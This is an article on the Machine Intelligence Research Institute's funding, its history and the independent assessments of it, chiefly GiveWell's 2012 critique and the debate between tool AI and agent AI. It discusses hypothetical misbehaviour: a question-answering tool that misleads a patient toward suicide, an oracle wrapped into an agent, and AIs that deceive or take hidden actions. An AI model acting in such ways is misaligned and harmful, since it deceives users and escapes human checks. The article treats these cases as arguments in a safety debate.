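# Independent charity evaluations and donor guides assessing MIRI

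## MIRI, its small donors and the people who assess it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that AI systems smarter than people could pose to humanity. For most of its existence it did mathematical and theoretical research intended to make such systems safe, funded largely by donations. Many of these came from small donors, individuals who gave their own money, usually from tens of dollars to some tens of thousands, and had no staff to investigate charities. Since 2010 several outsiders have published assessments of MIRI that these donors could use. The assessors disagreed about MIRI, and often about what would count as evidence that it was doing any good.

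According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a highly capable AI whose goals are compatible with human values. Early on, Yudkowsky wrote long essays on how to design one, and the Institute began work on a programming language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003. Later it put much of its effort into outreach. From 2006 it held the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology, and it hosted visiting fellows for months at a time.

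That period ended in the winter of 2012–13. Singularity University, a separate business with a confusingly similar name, bought the Summit in December. The Institute agreed to rename itself, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January along with "a singular focus on research". Its work teaching people to reason better went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI (2025) says it kept technical research as its main focus until about 2022 and then turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligent AI. A donation therefore paid mostly for outreach in 2009, for mathematics in 2016 and for a publicity campaign around a book in 2025.

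### Who pays for it

MIRI has had 4,872 contributors over its history, according to its *Top Contributors* list, last updated on 30 April 2026. Those who gave $5,000 or more can have their names and totals published, and the list has fewer than 200 names.

| Contributor | Total to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
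| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million |
| About 130 listed contributors with totals under $50,000, added together | $2.3 million |

Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money for MIRI had arrived by July 2022, when the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page put the total at over $14.7 million. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Tallinn co-founded Skype. Tallinn's own line in the table understates his support, since he does most of his grantmaking through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

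The last row covers the upper end of the small donors, and together they come to less than half of what Buterin gave alone. Some 4,700 other contributors either gave less than $5,000 or preferred not to appear, and MIRI publishes no total for them. If they averaged $1,000 each, which is only a guess to fix the scale, they would add a little under $5 million. The five largest contributors gave about $28 million. (For recent supporters the totals include matching money that their gifts brought in, so all these figures are approximate.)

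The Institute relied more on small donors when outsiders first began to assess it, before Open Philanthropy made its first grant in 2016. In early 2011, staff estimated the previous year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Everyone else supplied at least half, so a few dozen people's decisions about whether to give could change what the Institute was able to do.

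### Why its research is hard to judge

GiveWell publishes research on charities to help donors decide where to give. Its *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) names four criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency, and room for more funding, meaning how much additional money a charity could use well. The method suits health programmes in poor countries. If researchers hand out mosquito nets in some villages but not in others and count the child deaths in each, a donor can use the measured effect and the charity's price per net to estimate the cost of preventing a death. The charity mainly has to show that the nets reach people who sleep under them. In *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*, GiveWell said it no longer expected charities to make a convincing case from their own data and instead looked to independent literature such as academic studies.

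MIRI's research has no measure comparable to the count of deaths. One of the Institute's main questions in 2011 was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same goal. An answer would be a piece of mathematics. No trial could measure the good it did, because that would depend on whether somebody later built such a program, used the answer and avoided a disaster that would otherwise have happened.

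A donor might instead ask whether the mathematics is good. Few people outside the field can tell, and a donor who consults an expert must first decide which expert to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, was in much the same position. He told the Institute's staff that his own intuitions mattered little because he knew so little about AI research, and that he relied on how better-informed people responded to the Institute's arguments.

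In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over whether anyone could yet make useful safety tools. Karnofsky compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn granted that nobody could put an exact value on such tools so far ahead of the need. But he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and said that this left him thinking like a man with a terminal disease, for whom trying something too early is better than doing nothing. His argument is a reason to want someone to do the research, but it doesn't help a donor tell a good research group from a bad one.

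Much of the public argument about these questions took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in February 2009, and the Institute described it as a key venue for recruitment. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to do the most good they can. In December 2016, a writer using the name Larks posted the first of a series of yearly reviews there, which assessed the published work of AI safety organisations and compared them as places to give. Most people who assessed MIRI on these sites already took the danger from AI seriously, so their doubts tended to concern MIRI and its plans, and their assessments are less useful to readers who reject the danger altogether.

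### What one more gift changes

Even a donor who thinks well of a charity has to ask what an extra gift would do. For example, a charity that spends $100,000 a year and has $50,000 in the bank has enough reserves for six months. It needs another $50,000 to get through the year and could usefully spend $30,000 more on a new researcher, so its room for more funding is $80,000. Gifts beyond that would only add to its reserves.

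Now suppose a foundation has promised to cover whatever part of the $80,000 is still missing in December. If a small donor sends $1,000, the foundation pays $79,000 instead of $80,000, and the charity ends the year with the same amount of money as it would have had without the gift. Donors call this funging. The small gift displaces part of the large one and leaves the foundation $1,000 to spend on something else. If the foundation had instead fixed its grant at $40,000 regardless of what others gave, the small gift would have left the charity with $1,000 more. Donors usually can't tell which policy a foundation follows.

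A donor who is unsure about the charity can also wait by putting the $1,000 in a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving. The money is irrevocably committed to charity, but the donor can recommend later which charity should get it. In the United States, the donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes into the fund.

Whether MIRI appears short of money depends on how large a reserve it should hold. MIRI aims to hold two years of spending. Late in 2025 it expected to spend about $8 million in the following year, which made its target $16 million, and to end the current year with $10 million if no more money came in. It therefore described itself as $6 million short, though a sceptic could say it had 15 months of spending in hand. MIRI argued that the larger reserve makes long projects and new hires possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also offered to match up to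 $1.6 million in donations. This is close to the reverse of funging, since each dollar donated up to that limit brought in another that MIRI would not otherwise have received.

### GiveWell's first look at the Institute

Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post from June, because several people had asked for his view of the Institute and of the value of donating to it. He had read LessWrong and a related blog and had spoken with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. He thought the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but he did not think donating to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He planned to learn more and said he would attend that year's Summit.

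In the comments under the post, one reader objected that Friendly AI did not fit GiveWell's standard method, and Karnofsky agreed. Another, Paul Crowley, asked whether even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh anything a charity could do for people alive today. Karnofsky accepted that claim if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that one should fund the charities then working on such risks. The arguments he heard for funding them sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the particular plans and people. He preferred projects that expected some tangible result in the short or medium term, because they could then be corrected in light of what actually happened.

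He also brought up Pascal's mugging, an argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh every ordinary consideration. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that small chances are often worth acting on. A voter in an American swing state may have one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Beckstead argued that a one-in-10-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could likewise be worth paying for, even though it lowers the risk by only one part in a billion on average. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used the term "mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very small.

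Beckstead answered that someone who can't name a probability can still be sure it lies above some floor. This works fairly well for the risk itself but less well for the claim that a given organisation will reduce it, which Karnofsky doubted. He allowed that someone confident that the Institute had better than a 0.01% chance of success would reach a different conclusion.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, with a few others present. His published notes describe a small operation that cost about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky's salary, about $80,000, was the highest. When asked whether substantially more money would mean substantially more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They said a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork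 for it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that staff in those years seemed to think they might build an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) well ahead of everyone else.

On GiveWell's criteria, the reply about funding nearly settled the question for new donors. Karnofsky also asked whether existing donors should keep giving to the Institute (a "hold") or stop (a "sell"). He did not decide, but said he would be swayed by achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercially viable inventions, or publications outside philosophy. He saw few of these, and argued that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce some along the way, perhaps in speech recognition or translation.

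The staff answered that they had changed direction several times, and that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI might help somebody build a dangerous system first. They agreed with him that Pascal's mugging was not a reason to give. The test he proposed was attractive because an outsider could apply it without following the mathematics, but a capable group could fail it if its work had no market. Tallinn made roughly this objection when the two men spoke that May, comparing the demand for commercial by-products to demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also be useful for something else.

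Tallinn, a programmer, vouched for the staff's intelligence, and he too thought they had enough money for their current work. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted whether ideas like "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what eventually happened. In comments reported in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky attributed his differences with Tallinn more to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use AI than to computer science. If he was right, better technical advice would not have done much to reduce their disagreement.

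Some of the Institute's sympathisers found the February interview discouraging. In the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was disappointed that the Institute had no definite plan for using more money. Another had given only £10, and explained that the secrecy around the work left donors with "absolutely no idea what the actual effect of donation is". A third defended the Institute, saying it needed money ready for when the right people turned up and could not expand the way a health programme can. People at the Institute later complained that Murray had not represented its positions well. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting and sent corrections to the notes before publication.

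In January 2012 a reader asked on the old blog post whether Karnofsky still held the same view. Karnofsky replied that he did, on all three points. He added that the Institute had since indicated that it could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how. That May he set out his objections at length on LessWrong.

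## GiveWell's 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute's argument, and the replies

Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on 11 May, only on LessWrong because he thought everyone who would want to read it would see it there. GiveWell could previously tell people who asked that the Institute was outside its scope. But GiveWell Labs had since begun to consider charities of every kind, so Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute.

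GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he warned readers not to assume that they had worked through each step. Part of his post criticised the Institute's staff and management and advised donors to withhold donations. The rest addressed the Institute's case for its work.

In 2011 Karnofsky had told the Institute's staff that his intuitions about AI mattered little. Since then he had talked at length with the Institute's supporters and with outsiders who knew the subject, and had found no clear answer to his objections. He now thought nobody could dismiss them as a layman's misunderstandings. Amodei and Beckstead read a draft of his post, as did Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser commented that the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the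 Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He thought the objection about tool AI was one of the wrong ones. Karnofsky counted this candour in the Institute's favour, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that it had authorised. Yudkowsky replied on tool AI in June, and Muehlhauser replied to the whole post in July.

### The Institute's case, as Karnofsky understood it

Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's argument as follows. In the next 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every way that matters. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and it will act to get the highest score it can. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world for that purpose, and people will not be able to stop it.

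Whether the AGI is safe then depends on whether people would want the outcomes that score highest. Under most rules they would not, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, and an AGI with such a rule would more or less wipe out humanity. So somebody must work out how to write a safe utility function before the first powerful AGI exists. Karnofsky called this knowledge "Friendliness theory". The Institute could use it to build a Friendly AI, or pass it on to whoever was building an AGI.

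Karnofsky thought the Institute's case was too vague to refute tightly. He set aside several common doubts, including whether AGI was near, whether it would be as powerful as the Institute supposed, and whether an unfriendly AGI might prefer to bargain with people. On bargaining, he pointed out that humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes but still haven't got rid of them, and that it's easy to imagine people choosing an honest deal with mosquitoes if they could make one. He would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been the only doubts.

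### Whether a Friendly AI would be safe

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had done everything it hoped to do. It had built an AGI and had a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-informed people had checked the argument. He put the chance that switching on the AGI would lead to a disaster as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI at over 90%.

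Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this. As an illustration, he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, on how cryptographers have had decades to learn how to prove that an encryption scheme is secure, yet still make mistakes in the proofs or leave something out of their definitions of security. Karnofsky also thought the programmers might fail to express their own values in the utility function, or might express them exactly and find that the values lead to terrible results. Even if the utility function were fine, the AGI's model of the world could be wrong in a way that nobody notices until the AGI has already changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them, and that the Institute's plan had no room for a trial.

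Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, suspected that the figure rested on a caricature in which the Institute proves a theorem and then trusts it. He agreed that most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone, even if the programmers could prove that the AI would never abandon those goals, but he said that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He asked how Karnofsky, if he had already allowed for that work and for ways of detecting errors, could be so sure that 100 capable people would miss something. Yudkowsky argued that human wishes are complicated, but that there is a limit to what anyone has to learn because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. Given two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome.

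Yudkowsky conceded a good deal with that last condition, because Karnofsky's complaint was that a wrong guess would carry an enormous penalty and that nobody would get another try. Yudkowsky's argument about the number was stronger, since Karnofsky had offered no way of arriving at 90% rather than, say, 50%.

Muehlhauser welcomed the acknowledgement of the difficulty and added other possible problems: the AI's values might shift when it revised its understanding of what the world is made of, the best researchers might not be clever enough, and the idea of a Friendly AI might be incoherent. But unless there was a safer alternative, he argued, these problems showed only that Friendliness theory could at best reduce the risk, as the Institute had always said. To use invented numbers, if an AGI built without the theory ends in disaster 99% of the time and one built with it does so 91% of the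 time, the theory is worth having even though it usually fails. Muehlhauser concluded that the objection depended on the claim that tool AI was safer.

Karnofsky disagreed, answering in the comments that even if tool AI proved no safer, other approaches might be, including some that nobody could think of until better software existed. He added that the Institute was not only warning that AGI was dangerous but also promoting a particular approach, which looked highly dangerous to him. Muehlhauser replied that comparing approaches was part of the work he wanted people to fund, and said the two of them seemed to be talking past each other.

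### Tool AI

Karnofsky used Google Maps to explain his alternative. The software generates several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it has no reason to trick him because it has no goal of getting him to drive anywhere.

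Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, according to a fixed set of data, D. A tool then displays the result, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can choose which kind to make if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky believed they could do so with practically all existing software. For example, when Watson, IBM's question-answering program, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it spoke its answers aloud, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidates with a score beside each.

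This objection challenged the step in the Institute's case that gives an AGI a utility function to maximise. A tool would have no overall goal, Friendly or otherwise. Karnofsky expected AGI to take this form by default. He argued that a tool powerful enough to count as AGI could also help people solve the problem of Friendliness and let them test a utility function before using it to control anything. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing on the idea. Its writers discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but treated them as agents that people had confined.

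### What Tallinn had said about it

The idea went back to the 2011 exchange, mostly by email after the phone call, in which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a program that Karnofsky had sketched in rough code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, U. For each possible action, a, it uses the data, D, to predict an outcome, f(a, D), and calculates the score, U(f(a, D)). Its last line reports the highest-scoring action to the user. Only the prediction function, f, would need to do anything that existing people and computers can't. Karnofsky imagined that programmers would copy it from human thinking and run it on better hardware.

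Tallinn thought it would be trivial to turn such an oracle into an agent. Somebody could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the oracle for which data packets to send to the internet to reach some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sent them. Karnofsky granted that such an extension was probably easy to write, but he doubted that people would want to use one before they were very confident it was safe. Google Maps, for comparison, does not drive a car unless the owner takes the extra step of connecting it. He worried more about a greedy owner who used the program's advice to take over the world, and that person would have no use for Friendliness theory.

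Tallinn also expected rival groups to face strong pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless person to switch on such a program would probably win before a race could develop.

### Hidden failures in tools

Yudkowsky replied that an instruction to only make suggestions was "in the end, just more English". He went through the 2011 sketch looking for parts that nobody knew how to write.

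A general planner would have to find good answers while looking at only a tiny share of the possible actions, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. Even Google Maps does not check every route. And even for a Rubik's Cube, where a computer can calculate exactly what each turn will do, people needed 30 years, by Yudkowsky's account, to find a method that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer.

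The line that reports the answer is no easier. Suppose the program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. The user asks why, but no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers might then make the program favour plans whose results people can understand and whose predictions come true. Yudkowsky illustrated what could go wrong with an example from a LessWrong reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it and that nothing will help, because it has calculated that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

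Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. He argued that people would read a summary of the plans, so the programmers would need a rule for what to include, and this rule would take over the role of the Friendly utility function. The programmers could not choose the rule by comparing summaries, because they would not know what the summaries left out. Armstrong accepted that spot checks would still make a tool safer than a free agent, but not by enough to rely on.

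Karnofsky tried to state the disagreement more precisely in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He supposed that programmers had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a general agent. They could write a program that computed the best plan, printed it in readable form and answered questions about its effects, but contained no code for carrying it out. They would inspect the plan and adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. After many good results, they might automate more of the process. He argued that this was better than developing a theory before any AGI existed, because the programmers could learn from experiments.

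Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do what Karnofsky wanted. Its equation scores only the agent's own sensory input, so it can't express a goal about the outside world, and nobody could read its internal predictions. He then raised a problem that other designs would share. Every plan has too many effects for a user to read a full list, so the program has to select the ones people care about. In his example, two plans might both get his grandmother out of a burning house, but only one might save her music collection. A program with no information that people value music might not mention the difference.

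Karnofsky replied that programmers already deal with problems like these. He could make no sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could get the information he needed from the map, and he asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky objected that other people had their own favourite comparisons, such as biological evolution or the industrial revolution, and that the list could go on indefinitely. He said AI had never come from extending ordinary software. He did plan to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky was still unclear why any of this favoured proof over experiment, and asked for examples of existing software that people had needed to prove safe before running it. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation code.

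The exchange ended roughly there. Yudkowsky had shown that a powerful tool could do harm without anyone intending it, and that preventing this would take a good deal of skilled work. Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were safer than agents. The examples of the patient and the grandmother don't refute that, since an agent could make the same mistakes and act on them before anyone had read its output.

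### Agents and specialists

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge that the Institute had neglected tool AI. He wrote that people had proposed too many obvious solutions for the Institute to have answered them all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with AI, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AIs that valued a particular kind of complexity. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, which did not mention tool AI as a solution. Yudkowsky also disagreed that most software makes suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

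Muehlhauser added that caution by some developers would not be enough, because agents are powerful and people therefore have reasons to build them. He argued that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world, but he acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed otherwise.

Karnofsky had considered the race to build agents in his post. He argued that a programmer who launches an agent to get ahead of everyone else is already ignoring ordinary caution. Friendliness theory would slow the project down, so he saw no reason to expect such a person to use it. He thought security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents would help more. Tallinn had offered an answer in 2011, when he said the Institute's work would make it more likely that the people who developed such systems cared about safety. That influence on AI developers could be a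 reason to value the Institute even if its mathematics produced nothing useful.

The Institute's other answer was that people would need specialists in Friendly AI whether they built tools or agents. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not use it to sell bananas. He argued that tools and agents would be much alike internally. Both need a model of the world, for example, and somebody has to make sure that the model correctly identifies the user whose wishes count. If he was right, donors did not have to decide which kind of AI was safer before they gave, but they did have to believe that the Institute could find and train people with these skills, which Karnofsky also doubted.

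### Whether the theory would matter

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. It assumed a sudden jump from the specialised programs of 2012 to a machine better than people at everything. He thought specialised programs might instead improve in one field after another until they had changed the world beyond recognition, making any earlier theory useless. In 2011 he had imagined a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and nothing else, that could quickly outdo all the Institute's work.

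He argued that even after a sudden jump, "Friendly" might not describe anything separate from "intelligent". As far as he knew, programmers judged Watson's intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's Siri by whether it helped people. If that continued, they would make an AI more intelligent largely by making it do more of what people wanted. He thought it over 90% likely that the contrast between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

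This figure is separate from his estimate that a Friendly AI would end in disaster, which applied only if the Institute managed to build one. Together, the two estimates explain his view that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, but would increase that risk if it had any effect.

Tallinn had already made the same complaint about Karnofsky's argument in 2011, that it relied on too many assumptions. To conclude that the Institute's work was worthless, he wrote, one had to believe that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. (Three independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 73% chance of all being true.) He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure of the whole combination, and put his own estimate below 10% simply because so many claims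 had to be true together. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but that it captured his main intuitions. He also had another reason for the same conclusion, since he thought specialised programs would probably make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

In his July 2012 reply, Muehlhauser denied that the Institute was betting on one detailed forecast. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would be experts in "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", and that part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant. He also argued that the danger did not depend on a sudden jump, because machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like. He thought research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and that it should start at once because some of the problems could take a long time to solve.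 Yudkowsky argued that building a philosopher AI would be as hard as building a Friendly AI, because its owners could ask it which AI to build. He added that it was unclear how they could know that its answers were right.

Karnofsky distinguished three missions the Institute might have: to build a Friendly AI, to develop a theory that others could use, or to reduce the risks from AI by whatever means seemed best. He conceded that his criticisms had less force if the mission was the third. But a mission that broad gives outsiders much less to check than a promise to develop a theory, where the group can say what it will deliver and when, and outsiders can compare it with anyone else attempting the same thing. Donors therefore need stronger evidence that the group's people are exceptional, and Karnofsky did not think the Institute had supplied it.

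This was probably the most useful part of the exchange for a small donor. Muehlhauser's broader description of the Institute's work made that work less likely to become irrelevant, but it also made it harder to say what would count as failure. Karnofsky thought that, except on tool AI, most of his remaining disagreements with the Institute were about how broad its mission should be and how high a standard donors should hold it to. On tool AI, both sides had made strong claims about the technology itself.

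### The dispute since AI models became agents

In April 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Ben West (2023) asked in the EA Forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* who had been right. JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but showed very little agency. Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were heading for agents by default. He said he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to carry out long series of actions without people.

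The independent writer Gwern had made a similar argument to Kokotajlo's in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that AIs that act for themselves learn better and are worth more money than those that only advise people, so they would outcompete tool AIs.

Developers did not need five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", code that connects the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory so that it can pursue a goal with much less human help. Tallinn's master program would have been very simple scaffolding, since it queried a predictor for an action and then carried it out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to be able to use its tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions,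 and to make changes on a computer as well as describe them.

Agents have since taken on much larger jobs. In November 2026, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) described a test in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which worked around the clock for eight days, and the result runs on a laptop.

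So people do build agents for ordinary commercial reasons, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect so little demand for them. He was partly right about the order of events. ChatGPT began as something close to a tool, writing text for a person to use, and developers later gave such models more power to act, through trial and error. He also predicted that developers would wait until they were very confident of safety, and it is doubtful that they did. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products, although companies may test more than they publish.

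The arrival of agents does not show that the Institute's theory was useful. Developers built them without a finished theory of Friendliness, so nobody has seen what one would have changed. The theory also concerned an AI with an explicit utility function, and language models work differently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recalled an illustration that Nate Soares of MIRI had used about six years earlier. A sorcerer's apprentice tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot running on a language model to fill the cauldron and stop, since ChatGPT already understood most requests as people meant them.

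This is fairly close to Karnofsky's suggestion that programmers would build Friendliness into an AI in the course of making it intelligent, though he later changed his mind about a good deal. But the commenter thought that worries about AIs seeking power or deceiving people were still valid. Another reader argued that ChatGPT was in some ways harder to predict than a program with an explicit goal, because it might be taking actions it didn't display. Under West's post, a reader called RobertM went further and called the whole distinction confused. He argued that if an AI can devise plans that change the world more effectively than people can, the danger is almost the same whether the AI or a person carries them out.

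## GiveWell's 2012 judgement of the organisation and its advice to withhold donations

Unlike a charity that hands out mosquito nets, the Singularity Institute had no proven method to repeat. Karnofsky therefore gave heavy weight in his May 2012 post to the competence of its people, a kind of discussion that GiveWell had never published before. He knew it could look personal or mean-spirited. He used only information that the Institute had made public, and he thought its staff and supporters would rather hear all of his criticism than have him spare their feelings. (He meant this as high praise.)

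Karnofsky judged the organisation negatively and said he would be extremely wary of funding such a group even if he fully accepted its mission. People who imagine what a charity might achieve tend to think of charities they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones. He thought this habit makes a weak organisation look more promising than it is.

### Arguments, endorsements and outside tests

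Karnofsky had read most of the enormous amount of argument the Institute had published, but found no clear answer to his three objections to its case for Friendly AI. Because one of the Institute's main goals was to warn people about AI, he took the lack of clear and concise arguments as a sign of poor general competence.

Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) conceded much of this. Muehlhauser quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to describe a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson but found Yudkowsky's points too unclear to set down, and commented, "I know the feeling!" He explained that the Institute's researchers had worked out far more in conversation than they had had time to write up. That may well have been true, but donors could not check arguments that had not been written down.

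Karnofsky also expected that the Institute would have attracted more impressive endorsements if it had argued well for such important claims. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky said that his view would shift somewhat if they clearly and publicly supported the Institute's arguments.

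Karnofsky had already heard of one endorsement from inside the field. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, the lead developer of artificial general intelligence at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Muehlhauser still accepted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it hadn't tried very hard to get them. If so, the shortage of endorsements reflected the quality of the Institute's management more, and the quality of its arguments less, than Karnofsky supposed.

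Karnofsky also complained, as he had in 2011, that the Institute avoided tests it might fail, such as trying to produce a commercial invention. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates that the Institute had published by 2012, but found their goals either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), a review that the Institute posted that July, partly supports his criticism. The plan had set no dates for its goals, and the review judged that the Institute had met the first, clarifying the open problems in its field, "to some degree", a phrase that could describe almost any amount of progress.

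Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would generally distract the Institute from its mission, and that a group concerned with events 30 years away can't get quick feedback on its forecasts. But he acknowledged that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on similar questions and had many peer-reviewed publications, and that its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had received some major awards. This weakens the excuse that the subject was too difficult or strange for outside recognition.

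### Rationality and the use of staff time

Many of the Institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, or had unusual insight into what rationality is. Karnofsky knew of no good evidence for this. Supporters referred him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. He had read most of them and enjoyed them, but pointed out that someone can write an enjoyable and plausible series about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or accumulated wealth and power.

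He thought an unjustified belief of this kind would do practical harm. When outsiders rejected an argument, the staff would blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of improving the argument. They would hire people who already agreed with them and put too much trust in untested theories. He saw signs of several of these problems at the Institute.

Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. But Karnofsky thought rationality was a strong predictor among people with the education and security that most of the Institute's supporters enjoyed. Muehlhauser replied that the studies he relied on had looked at privileged Westerners.

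A reader suggested they were measuring different things. Psychologists test for obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The reader doubted that such errors were anyone's biggest problem, and thought Karnofsky was better than the Institute's people at avoiding the mistakes that matter in practice. Muehlhauser wondered whether running a small business for five years might be better training than the exercises his colleagues favoured. He believed the staff were more rational than most people, but admitted they had often overestimated themselves and that the Institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

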